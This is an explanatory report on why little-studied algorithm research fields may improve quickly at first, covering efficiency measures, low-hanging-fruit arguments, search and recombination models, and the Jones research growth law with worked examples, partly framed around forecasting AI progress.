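# Low-Hanging Fruit in Algorithm Research: Why Little-Studied Fields Can Show Fast Early Gains

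## The claim and the terms it uses

An algorithm is a step-by-step method by which a computer solves a problem, and algorithm research is the search for better ones. Some of its specialities employ thousands of people and others only a handful, but the small ones do not always improve more slowly. In image recognition, one of the most crowded fields in computing, Epoch AI's *revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that better methods have been equivalent to doubling the available computing power every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Mixed integer programming, a branch of optimisation used in scheduling and production planning, has a much smaller research community. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that some of its programs had roughly doubled in speed each year on the same hardware. Grace adds that people noticed this field because it was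 improving quickly, so it may make small fields in general look faster than they are. Houdini, the top-rated chess program at the time of her survey, had a single developer.

A small field with a handful of researchers might improve as fast as one with thousands. One possible reason is that the small field still has easy discoveries left to make. These are usually called low-hanging fruit, meaning improvements that take little effort to find and remain only because few people have looked. This explanation is plausible but easy to state too loosely, because "small" and "fast" can each mean several things.

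### Progress, efficiency and doubling time

Algorithmic progress means using better methods, rather than better hardware, to get the same result with less computation or a better result with the same computation. A method's efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computation it needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so a method that needs half as much computation as another has twice the efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency the same way for AI, based on the computation it takes to train a system to a given level of capability.

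Suppose a delivery company has a program that takes 80 minutes to plan a day's routes. Four years later the company has a new program and a computer four times as fast, and an equally good plan takes 5 minutes. The whole speed-up is 16-fold, but the old program on the new computer would take 20 minutes, so the hardware accounts for a factor of four. The new program on the old computer would also take 20 minutes, and that second factor of four is the algorithmic progress. Efficiency has doubled twice in four years, which gives a doubling time of two years. In general:

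doubling time = years elapsed ÷ log₂(A at the end ÷ A at the start)

*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes a May 2020 OpenAI report that training a neural network to the level of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had come to need 44 times less computation. The long-run trend in chips would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and they attribute this to algorithmic progress. That is a halving about every nine months.

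Gains in quality need converting before they fit this scheme. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) do this for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, by asking how much extra computing speed would have produced the same gain in playing strength. They count a gain of E rating points as an efficiency factor of exp(E/143), so every 100 points about doubles efficiency. A program that gains rating points at a steady rate therefore grows exponentially in efficiency. Grace makes the general point that progress slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other, so calling progress "slowing" means little without naming the measure.

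Any figure for A also depends on the baseline and the scale. The baseline is the earlier method against which an improvement is measured. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) mentions a 142-fold speed-up on a benchmark task that came from replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard numerical library. That speed-up reflects the slowness of the starting code more than the frontier of the subject. Scale matters because the same invention can bring a large or a modest gain, depending on the level of performance at which it is measured. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small gains in smaller ones.

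### Three quantities behind the word "small"

Research effort is the work that goes into finding improvements, measured here in researcher-years. Past effort is the total a field has received so far. Present effort, written I, is the amount it now receives per year. The growth of effort is the rate at which I changes.

A field can be large by one of these measures and small by another, as two invented examples show. Timetabling has had 50 researchers every year for forty years, so its past effort is 2,000 researcher-years, its present effort is 50 a year, and its growth is zero. Paper-folding began three years ago with 25 researchers and has doubled every year since, to 50, 100 and now 200. Its past effort is 175 researcher-years, its present effort is 200 a year, and its growth is 100% a year. Paper-folding now has four times as many researchers as timetabling but less than a tenth of the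 past effort. Another year of work will increase past effort by 2.5% in timetabling and more than double it in paper-folding.

In this report, a "little-studied field" is one that has received little past effort, regardless of how much it receives now. Paper-folding fits this definition, unlike timetabling. The definition separates past from present effort because they have opposite effects in the growth law that economists use for research.

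Real fields rarely have such tidy numbers. Grace observes that effort is generally harder to measure than results, and that even when a chess program belongs to one person, it is unclear how many hours that person spends on it or how many of the ideas came from elsewhere. Houdini's developer, for example, credited two open-source engines with much of its strength. Growth in effort is also hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers can rise far faster than a broad one simply because it starts from a lower base.

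### The argument in premises

The low-hanging-fruit argument runs as follows.

1. When work on a problem begins, some of the possible improvements would take little effort to find.
2. Researchers tend to find those improvements before the harder ones.
3. So where past effort is small, many of the easy improvements remain.
4. An hour of research yields more where easy improvements remain than where only hard ones do.

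The conclusion is that new work in a little-studied field produces gains quickly, and more quickly than the same amount of work in an otherwise similar field with a long history.

Depletion means that progress slows because the easier improvements have already been made. Astral Codex Ten's *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* illustrates this with foragers at a new camp, who strip the ground beside their tents on the first day and have to walk further each day after that. As evidence that something similar happens across technology, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

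The first premise is an assumption that need not hold for every problem. Some problems may offer almost no improvements until somebody has a deep idea. Cunningham and Shetty compare improvements to apples at different heights on a tree, and suggest that trees differ in shape. They draw the tree for the initial training of language models as top-heavy for AI agents, because learning whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. They expect more low fruit in areas such as prompting, where a trial costs little. A young field with a top-heavy tree could progress slowly for years.

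The second premise, that researchers pick the low apples first, is stronger than the argument needs. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, human researchers find any unpicked apple at the same rate, however high it hangs, and after x units of human work the share left on the tree is e^(−rx), where r is the rate of finding. If one year of work picks half the apples, the next year's work picks a quarter of the original number and the year after that an eighth. The yearly harvest shrinks even though nobody picks the low apples first. If researchers do pick them first, the early years are better still, because the first apples picked also take the least effort.

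In Cunningham and Shetty's model, whether an optimisation is low-hanging also depends on the ability of whoever is looking for it. They call an optimisation low-hanging if an AI agent can reach it, so each stronger generation of agents can find new low-hanging optimisations in problems that have already been worked on. This differs from the situation in the premises above, because an improvement that became easy only last month, when a new tool arrived, did not survive through neglect.

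The third premise fails in two ways. First, an old field can regain easy improvements. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that each major breakthrough in AI, from AlexNet to large language models, raised the field's capacity for ideas, and that those ideas then ran out faster. Decades of past effort are then a poor guide to what remains. Second, people working on something else may have already found many of a new field's easy improvements. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, began in May 2024, and by the spring of 2026 the time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.4. Cunningham and Shetty describe a handful of its 77 records in detail and note that many others were imports from other projects. One bundle of known techniques gave a 32% speed-up, and another borrowed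 component gave 30%. A good part of the contest's early pace came from spillover, meaning research done in other fields.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion only compares fields at equal amounts of work. It does not imply that ten people in a new field will keep up with a thousand in an old one. For that, the new field's problems would have to be easier by enough to make up for having 990 fewer people, and only measurement can show how much easier they are.

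### Jumps, growth and progress per researcher

People who say that little-studied fields "progress fast" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

**Larger jumps.** In this version of the claim, single improvements in a little-studied field tend to be bigger. Checking it requires measuring each improvement separately against a sound baseline. The speedrun has such a record. The largest original contribution that Cunningham and Shetty describe in it, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%. Large jumps do not imply fast growth. A field that improves eightfold in one step and not at all for the rest of a six-year period makes the same total progress as a field that improves by 41% every year.

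The claim of **faster average growth** is that efficiency doubles in less time in little-studied fields than in well-studied ones. Testing it requires efficiency measurements over several years in fields with different amounts of past effort. It doesn't matter whether the gains came steadily or in jumps. The speedrun's time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4, which is five halvings in about two years. That is very fast, but one contest can't show whether less-studied fields generally improve faster.

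Another version of the claim is that a little-studied field makes **more progress per researcher**. This measure divides the field's growth rate by its present effort, so it requires a count of researchers as well as data on progress over time. The claim can be true even when the small field is growing more slowly. If ten researchers raise efficiency by 20% a year and a thousand researchers in another field double theirs, the big field is growing five times as fast, but each researcher in the small field contributes 20 times as much.

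Progress per researcher is also the version of the claim that least supports the low-hanging-fruit argument, because crowding would produce the same pattern. Crowding is the loss of output per person when many people work at once, through duplication, coordination or shared fashions. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) cites a finding by Chu and Evans that progress per head is slower in fields with more researchers, even among equally mature fields. A field's maturity is roughly a measure of how far its easy ideas have run out, so a gap between equally mature fields points to another cause. In the paper's own model, N researchers must keep absorbing each other's results before they can add to them, and the field's frontier advances at a speed of √(2N/π). Going from 10 researchers to 1,000 therefore makes the field ten times as fast and each researcher a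 tenth as productive, even if the easy ideas don't run out.

The same formula makes the original puzzle somewhat smaller. If the speed of progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, ten researchers can match a thousand when their problems are ten times as easy. They would need problems a hundred times as easy if speed rose in direct proportion.

### Why forecasters care

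Most of the interest in these questions comes from people trying to predict AI. Grace wrote her survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, to judge how algorithms might improve once machines as capable as humans exist. She wanted to know how fast algorithms improve, which bears on how long a takeoff in machine intelligence would last, and whether they improve smoothly or in jumps, which bears on how abrupt it would be. She also wanted to know how the pace depends on the number of researchers, which bears on whether AI systems doing AI research could contribute to their own improvement. She conceded that most of her data concerned results and not effort, so the effect of adding researchers remains largely an open question.

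Later forecasts still use evidence from other fields. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives most weight to language models, but it also draws on image recognition, game playing and a survey of algorithms in general, in which close to half the families had barely improved. It uses the general survey to check the AI figures and to suggest what might happen if AI moved to a very different kind of method. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of the returns to research effort, meaning the percentage growth in efficiency for each one per cent growth in effort once both grow steadily. The central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed in that range after AI research was fully automated, and nothing else held it back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. If returns were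 below 1, progress would gradually slow. Because the forecast is so sensitive to returns, it depends a good deal on whether its historical data come from a temporary phase.

In early 2021, Ajeya Cotra answered readers' questions online about her long report on when transformative AI might arrive (*AMA*, 2021). She explained that she extrapolated past rates of algorithmic progress, using Grace's survey and a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. One commenter, MaxRa, replied that fields such as logic solvers, factoring and scheduling seemed "only weakly analogous" to the search for general thinking ability. MaxRa's impression was that hundreds of researchers in those fields were studying specific problems in great depth for slight gains, whereas AI depended on pioneers finding new and fairly simple designs. MaxRa proposed looking at younger fields of computer science instead. Another commenter,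 abergal, pointed to a working paper that covered many more kinds of algorithm.

If the low-hanging-fruit argument is right, MaxRa's proposal would raise or lower the forecast depending on how old AI research is in the relevant sense. If a field's efficiency doubles every year for its first decade and every three years after that, someone who projects the first decade onto the second will expect a further 1,000-fold gain, when the actual gain is about tenfold. Someone who uses the second decade to forecast a field that is just starting will underestimate its gains. Cotra had already asked whether such considerations are "priced in" to the existing trend, which is a question for both forecasters. The measured trend for AI reflects whatever easy improvements its researchers have found so far, so a forecaster has reason to depart from it only if the supply of easy improvements is about to change.

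## Why early discoveries in a field tend to be cheap

The low-hanging-fruit argument requires early research to be more productive than later research, which could happen for several reasons. People may start with whatever looks easiest. Even if they search at random, each improvement makes their best result harder to beat. When nobody knows how hard the problems are, researchers still solve the easy ones first. Researchers in a new field can also borrow what an older field has worked out. Each of these processes rests on its own assumptions, so a field may benefit from one and not from the others.

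### Trying the easiest things first

In an analogy from the blog Astral Codex Ten, foragers strip the ground nearest their camp before walking further. Each forager has twelve hours of daylight, and untouched ground yields 100 points an hour. The first forager starts picking at the edge of camp and collects 1,200 points. Much later, the ground near camp is bare and the ground six hours away is half depleted. A forager who walks for six hours and picks for six now collects only 300 points, because the walk halves the picking time and the depleted ground yields half as much per hour. In research, the walk represents the time it takes to learn what earlier people found.

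The walk to less depleted ground hurts part-time foragers most. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a weaver who forages for two hours a day. At a new camp, she gathers a sixth as much as someone who forages for twelve. Once the ground nearby is 99% depleted, she gathers 2 points, while a full-timer who walks three hours to half-depleted ground gathers 450. If the analogy holds, amateurs should make a larger share of the discoveries in young fields.

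In Alexander's analogy, the foragers also find an unknown cave full of mushrooms just outside the camp. For a short while, the people who explore it do as well as the first foragers did. In the same way, a new field can open up late in the history of science. His example is machine learning, where Newton and Einstein could not make the early discoveries because they had no suitable chips.

Researchers often can't tell how hard a problem is until they have solved it, and the size of the early advantage depends on how well they guess. In *Areas of endeavour*, Owen Cotton-Barratt compares several ways of choosing problems. His example is a field with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125. Researchers who can rank the problems by difficulty solve them in order, while those who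 know nothing about difficulty spread their effort equally over all the unsolved ones. The right-hand column below gives the result of spreading effort equally, and the middle column applies the same set-up to researchers who rank perfectly.

| Total effort spent | Problems solved with perfect ranking | Problems solved with no ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
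| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

With perfect ranking, researchers solve 49 problems in the first 200 units of effort and only 31 in the next 800. With no ranking, they solve 16 in the first 200 and 42 in the next 800, so progress per unit still falls, but much less steeply. The first solution also arrives only after every problem has received a full unit of effort. A field whose researchers can't tell easy problems from hard ones may therefore appear to make no progress at first.

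Cotton-Barratt expects real researchers to fall somewhere between the two columns. He argues that a field's total output will then grow roughly with the logarithm of its total effort, so each doubling of effort adds roughly the same benefit. In the middle of the example, researchers with perfect ranking solve about 14 more problems with each doubling. The rule holds only if the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and have little connection with their benefits. It also fails if one discovery is far more valuable than all the others.

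The rule is least reliable at the very start of a field, where Cotton-Barratt thinks returns may be better than logarithmic. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. Under the square-root rule, going from 100 contributors to 400 doubles the number of first-rate contributors. Under the logarithmic rule, it adds only as many as going from 25 to 100 did. The finding fits the low-hanging-fruit argument, but Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress.

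### Random search and the rising record

Now suppose that researchers can't tell in advance which ideas will be good. Each new idea is an independent draw from the same pool, and they keep the best one so far. Later ideas are as good on average as early ones, but they have a higher record to beat. The nth idea sets a record with probability 1/n, because each of the first n ideas is equally likely to be the best. Summing these probabilities gives an average of about 2.9 records from the first 10 ideas and about 4.6 from the next 990.

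The formula works well for weather. In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, Ned Glick counted record highs and lows in Vancouver's monthly rainfall over 65 years, reading each series both forwards and backwards. The formula predicts an average of 4.76 records per series, and his 48 counts averaged 4.77. The formula fails for athletics, where British competitors broke records far more often than it predicts because recruiting and training kept improving. The slowdown therefore depends on results being drawn from the same pool over time.

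The economist Samuel Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, built a model of industrial research on this kind of search. An earlier version of the model, Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, gives the rate of new records for a single product as:

records per year = research effort this year ÷ all research effort so far

This holds for any smooth distribution of ideas after many draws. Of the previous section's two invented fields, timetabling has 50 researchers and 2,000 researcher-years of past work, so the expected number of records on a given problem in the coming year is about 0.025. Paper-folding has 200 researchers and only 175 researcher-years of past work, so its expected number is about 0.76, roughly 30 times as high with four times as many researchers.

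If staffing is constant, the number of people cancels out of the formula. A field of ten people and a field of a thousand, both founded ten years ago, will now be setting records on each problem at the same rate, about 0.1 a year. The larger field has set more records and has better methods as a result, but it set those extra records early. This is a strong form of the low-hanging-fruit argument, and it holds even though nobody in the model can tell which discoveries are easy.

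How much each new record improves on the last depends on the tail of the distribution, or how quickly ideas become rarer as they get better. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) works out how the best of K ideas grows for a range of distributions. With an exponential tail, where each step up in quality cuts the number of better ideas by the same proportion, the best idea grows with log K. With a normal distribution (a bell curve), it grows more slowly, with the square root of log K. With a power law, where the chance that an idea exceeds quality x is x^(−a), it grows with K^(1/a). The averages below use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential with mean 1, and a power law with a = 2 that starts at quality 1.

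| Distribution of ideas | Average best of 10 | Average best of 1,000 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.1-fold |
| Exponential | 2.9 | 7.5 | 2.6-fold |
| Power law | 5.7 | 56 | 9.9-fold |

All three rows have the same expected number of records between the tenth idea and the thousandth. Under the exponential distribution, each record adds the same amount of quality on average, so the percentage gain shrinks as the best method improves. Under the power law, each record multiplies quality by the same factor on average, here about 1.65. Early research has the greatest advantage where the tail is thin, because later records are then both rarer and proportionally smaller.

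The tail of a distribution can change shape depending on what is measured. Jones points out that if the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential distribution, the quantity follows a power law. Chess ratings track the logarithm of efficiency, so if each new record adds the same number of points, each raises efficiency by the same percentage.

Even with a power law, growth slows when staffing is constant. With a = 2, quality grows by about 5% a year after ten years of search and 2.5% a year after twenty. *Innovation as a search process*, a short set of notes on Kortum's model, attributes the slowdown to researchers searching the same pool while the best method improves. When a = 2, each doubling of the best method's quality makes the next improvement four times as rare. According to the notes, improvements keep coming at a constant rate if people learn from each success where to look, so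 that the worst idea they consider gets better in step with the best.

Algorithm researchers often modify the current best program instead of starting afresh, so their ideas are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed pool. Jones leaves correlated ideas for later work, though he thinks his results would still hold if the correlation faded quickly. Random search is best read as a lower limit on how cleverly people search. It shows that an early advantage can arise even when people search at random, but not that every real field must slow down at the rate 1/n.

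### When discoveries create new ideas

A stronger objection is that each discovery may make new ones possible. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Each successful idea can then be combined with others, so research might get easier as a field ages.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models in which ideas combine to produce new ones, starts with 100 ideas. They form 4,950 pairs, and if 1% of the pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds and is explosive by the sixth. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution, which in their account had to follow a very long period of slow change.

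A field that advances by combining pairs of ideas would gain little at first. If it starts with only 10 ideas, it has 45 pairs to test, and at a 1% success rate it would find less than one useful combination on average. Even a few researchers would soon run out of pairs to test.

But in the model, early rounds have few pairs to test, while the return on each test stays the same. A useful pair takes 100 tests on average in both the first round and the sixth. Weitzman argues that the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones eventually limits growth. To illustrate this, the psychohistory essay supposes that each test costs $1 million. If the United States spent its entire 2020 output of $21 trillion on research, it could test 21 million pairs a year, but the sixth round has 153 million. Once a field has more combinations than it can test, recombination alone gives the same yield per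 hour of work early and late.

The early advantage returns when ideas differ in quality and only the best one counts. Suppose the quality of combinations follows a bell curve centred on zero. When the best method has quality 0, one new combination in two beats it. At quality 1, about one in six does. At quality 5, researchers have to try more than 3 million combinations to find a better one. Jones shows that growth in the number of combinations can exactly offset this increasing difficulty, because N ingredients make 2^N combinations. The quality of the best method then grows at a steady exponential rate, as long as the number of ingredients that researchers have explored also grows exponentially.

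Jones's result requires that people can discard useless combinations with almost no effort. He defends this assumption by noting that chess grandmasters sort through enormous numbers of lines of play and often find the best move. If every combination took real effort to examine, progress would slow instead. Kortum had pointed to the flat number of patents that American inventors received, around 40,000 in 1915, 1950 and 1985, as evidence that improvements were getting harder to find. Jones replies that a count of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, which fits a growing flow of ideas better. Changes in patent law and the rise of computing make both series hard to interpret, and both cover a whole economy rather than a single field.

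People can keep finding new ideas across an economy even as each field runs short of them. Jason Crawford makes this point about technology in general in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, arguing that some areas slow down while people keep discovering new ones. Recombination, or making new ideas by combining existing ones, is therefore a good objection to the view that progress as a whole must slow. It counts against the claim about little-studied fields only where a field's new discoveries come mainly from combining its earlier ones. Even then, the objection matters most in a field with very little to combine.

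### Problems of unknown difficulty

The search models concern repeated improvements to one method, but many research problems are one-off, and people often begin them without knowing whether they will take a week or a century. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt makes the simplifying assumption that such a problem will be solved once total effort reaches some amount D, which nobody knows in advance.

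Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of D might consider a difficulty between 10 and 100 hours as likely as one between 10,000 and 100,000. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing evidence, and this one is called log-uniform, because it is flat on a logarithmic scale. If D lies somewhere between x and y hours, then:

chance of success within z hours = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

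Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 1 hour to a million hours to solve, and each doubling of effort is equally likely to contain the solution. That range spans about 20 doublings, so each has about a 5% chance, judged before work begins. Going from 10 hours to 20 has the same chance as going from 100,000 to 200,000, but takes a ten-thousandth of the additional work.

Failure changes the odds because it rules out the easy possibilities. After 10 hours without success, doubling the effort takes 10 more hours and has a 6% chance of success. After 10,000 hours without success, it takes 10,000 more hours and has a 15% chance. The chance per doubling is higher, but the average chance per hour is about 400 times lower than on the barely studied problem.

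Progress in a field with 100 problems like this will slow down even though none of the problems gets harder. Suppose researchers spend up to 10 hours on each problem, moving on when they solve it. They will use about 900 hours and solve about 17. To solve another 17, they have to raise the limit to 100 hours for each remaining problem, which takes roughly 6,500 more hours. Progress slows because the easy problems are solved first, even if nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

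The log-uniform prior is a rough approximation. Cotton-Barratt suggests it for cases where no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than about 30% likely, and in the example each such range has a probability of 17%. He also considers a Pareto distribution, a power law applied to difficulty, though one commenter asked why difficulties should follow it. Under both priors, the chance that the next hour succeeds is roughly proportional to 1/z, where z is the effort so far, so the exact choice is not very important.

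The approximation fails when people know something about the minimum or maximum effort a problem can take. If a solution needs 1,000 hours of routine work plus an unknown amount of insight, the first 1,000 hours can't produce it. An algorithm field would start slowly for this reason if researchers had to build a simulator before they could test any ideas. There may also be a tedious method that is sure to work after 100,000 hours. The chance of success then jumps as effort approaches that figure, and late work is more likely to succeed than the 1/z rule implies.

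### When neglect is a warning

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) turns the same reasoning into a rule for choosing what to work on. The value of a little extra research is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, z is past effort, and k measures how tractable the problem is. All else equal, a problem with a hundredth of the past effort deserves a hundred times the priority.

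All else may not be equal, because people often have reasons for leaving a problem alone. Specialists may have looked at it, judged it hopeless and moved on without recording any effort. In that case, a small z is partly a sign of difficulty. The log-uniform prior is then wrong, because it gives weight to easy solutions that informed people have already ruled out.

Cotton-Barratt splits k into three parts. The first reflects how much more work might be needed, and it varies little because it depends on a logarithm. Raising the estimate from 100 times the effort so far to 10,000 times only halves it. The second is the probability that the problem has a solution at all, and the third adjusts for whether a solution is plausible yet. The second is close to zero for a perpetual-motion machine, as is the third for a voyage to another star, so a lack of earlier attempts doesn't make either of them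 promising.

A warning that a neglected problem is hard may have to be almost certainly right to cancel out the advantage of neglect. In the earlier example, one problem has had 10 hours of past effort and the other 10,000, and the next hour on the first is worth about 400 times as much. Suppose people ignored the first because specialists thought it would need at least 10,000 hours. If that judgement is certainly right, the next hour on it is worthless. If the judgement has a 90% chance of being right and is otherwise uninformative, the next hour is still worth about 40 times as much as an hour on the other problem. The advantage disappears only when the probability reaches 99.75%.

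Specialists are probably that reliable about perpetual motion, but they are much less likely to be that reliable about whether a better scheduling program exists, especially if they formed their opinion before the current tools arrived. The objection is also weaker for a field that has only just become possible, since nobody has had a chance to examine and reject it. It is most serious for old problems that many capable people knew about and few chose to attempt.

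### Borrowing from older fields

In the last process, researchers in the new field can borrow methods already found elsewhere, as the nanoGPT speedrunners did for many of their records. This works even if the new field has no easy discoveries of its own. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, gives the example of programmers who build new applications from reusable libraries.

Suppose an older field has ten techniques that each took 200 researcher-days to discover. A new field tries all ten, spending 5 researcher-days on each, and five of the techniques work, each cutting running time by 20%. After those 50 days, the new field's programs run about three times as fast. The older field spent 1,000 days discovering those five techniques, so the newcomers appear to be 20 times as productive. The example assumes that the newcomers know about the techniques, that adapting one takes little time, and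 that the gains multiply when several work together.

In terms of Kortum's search model, the new field begins with a better pool of ideas than the older one had. Kortum left such effects out for simplicity, but suggested adding them by letting successful research create general knowledge that shifts the pool.

Borrowing also answers part of the recombination objection. The field with 10 ideas and 45 pairs had too few ideas to get started. If it can draw on 100 ideas from a neighbouring field, it gains 1,000 pairs that combine one of its own ideas with one of the neighbour's, and at a 1% success rate about ten of those will be useful. Most new algorithm fields have such neighbours, so a long, slow start caused by a lack of ideas to combine is probably rare among them.

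However, the supply of ready-made methods is limited. Once the newcomers have tried all ten techniques, their further progress depends on their own discoveries and on how quickly the older field produces new methods. If the older field is slowing down, the newcomers' gains from borrowed methods will slow too, even if hardly anyone has worked on the new field's problems yet.

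## Past effort and present effort have opposite effects

In Kortum's search model, present effort raises the rate of new records and past effort lowers it. Economists who study research usually use a more flexible growth law with separate parameters for depletion and crowding, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe whole economies. With values for both parameters, we can calculate how fast a little-studied field should improve and when its advantage should end.

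### The Jones law

The law is:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

On the left, dA/dt is how much efficiency, A, rises per year. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, so a value of 0.2 means efficiency is growing at 20% a year.

The term I^λ on the right is the contribution of present effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number raises the growth rate by only 32% because of crowding. If λ is 0, the number of researchers makes no difference.

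The factor A^(−β) represents depletion. It shrinks as efficiency, A, rises, and A reflects past effort because earlier research produced that efficiency. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29% if the number of researchers stays the same. With β at 0 there is no depletion, and a negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier. The constant θ represents how fertile the field is in other respects.

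An earlier model, published by the economist Paul Romer in 1990, is the special case in which β is 0 and λ is 1, so growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Romer saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. But *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year while its research spending has risen substantially. Jones added diminishing returns to reconcile steady growth with rising research spending.

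### A field with constant effort

Suppose the number of researchers never changes. Multiplying both sides of the law by A^β gives:

A^(β−1) (dA/dt) = θ I^λ

By the chain rule, the left side is the rate of change of A^β divided by β. So A^β rises by βθI^λ every year, and if I is constant, that is the same amount each year. Starting from efficiency A0, the path is a straight line:

A^β = A0^β + βθI^λ t

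Putting this back into the law gives the growth rate after t years:

growth rate = 1 ÷ (β(t + t0)), where t0 = A0^β ÷ (βθI^λ)

The constant t0 is the number of years the field would have needed, at its present level of effort, to reach its starting efficiency from nothing. A field with little past effort has a small t0, and its efficiency grows quickly at first. The growth rate falls to half its initial value after t0 years and to a quarter after 3t0 years. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

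If β is positive and effort is constant, growth is fastest on the first day. The law therefore can't describe the slow start of a field whose researchers must first build a simulator or collect enough ideas to combine. It applies once they start finding improvements.

### A field with growing effort

Efficiency can grow at a constant rate only if the right side of the law is constant too. Depletion then has to cancel exactly against the growth in effort, which requires A^β and I^λ to grow equally fast. Writing g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_I for that of effort:

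β g_A = λ g_I, so g_A = (λ/β) g_I = r g_I

This is where the returns to research effort, r, come from. The formula no longer includes the size of the field, so two fields with the same r, one with ten researchers and one with ten thousand, will eventually improve at the same rate if their staffs grow at the same rate.

An equation in Cunningham and colleagues gives the path towards that rate. With constant β and λ, the growth rate changes each year by a proportion λg_I − βg_A. Efficiency growth slows if it is faster than r times effort growth, and speeds up if it is slower. Suppose β is 0.5, λ is 0.4 and effort grows by 20% a year, so that efficiency grows by 16%. If the field suddenly doubles its staff and then expands at the same rate as before, efficiency growth jumps to 21% and drifts back towards 16%, leaving efficiency about 74% higher than it would otherwise have been.

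### When the large field overtakes

The values β = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 are close to what Erdil and colleagues estimate for the chess program Stockfish, and they give r = 0.8. The table compares a large field in steady growth with a small field whose t0 is one year. It also includes two variations on the small field, one with a tenth of the effort and one whose effort grows as fast as the large field's.

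| Years from start | Large field, effort growing 20% a year | Small field, constant effort | Small field, a tenth of that effort | Small field, effort growing 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 200% | 80% | 200% |
| 1 | 16% | 100% | 57% | 106% |
| 4 | 16% | 40% | 31% | 48% |
| 11.5 | 16% | 16% | 14% | 25% |
| 20 | 16% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

These are rates at a moment in time. The small field's rate falls from 200% to 100% during the first year, while its efficiency quadruples. After 11.5 years, its rate falls below the large field's. By then the small field's efficiency has risen 156-fold and the large field's about sixfold. The large field's total gain doesn't catch up until about 49 years after the start, so a long-run average could make the small field look faster decades after it had become slower.

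Cutting the small field's effort to a tenth divides its initial growth rate by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, to 80%. The small field still starts out growing five times as fast as the large field, but the large field overtakes it after ten years. If λ were 1, the same cut would reduce the small field's initial rate to 20%, barely above the large field's 16%. Whether a small field can keep up therefore depends on crowding as well as depletion.

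When the small field's effort also grows by 20% a year, the large field never overtakes it. The small field's rate approaches 16% from above, so its early advantage gradually fades. In the other two cases, the large field overtakes the small one because the small field's effort stops growing while the large field keeps adding people fast enough to offset depletion.

The last column also shows that dividing efficiency growth by effort growth can overestimate r in a young field. After four years the calculation gives 48% ÷ 20%, or 2.4, three times the true value. Erdil and colleagues found a gap of about the same size in Stockfish's record. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, which puts r at about 1. They justify the division by pointing to the steady pace of past progress. If part of that progress comes from an early advantage that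 has yet to fade, the true r is lower.

### Neglect followed by attention

When a field starts from almost nothing, the law takes a form much like Kortum's:

growth rate = I^λ this year ÷ (β × the sum of I^λ over all past years)

With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.4, efficiency in the invented timetabling field is growing by 5% a year after forty years with a steady 50 researchers. In paper-folding, which has expanded from 25 researchers to 200, efficiency is growing by 113% a year. Had the field stayed at 25, the rate would be 67%. Most of the difference between the two fields comes from paper-folding's youth, and the rest from its expansion.

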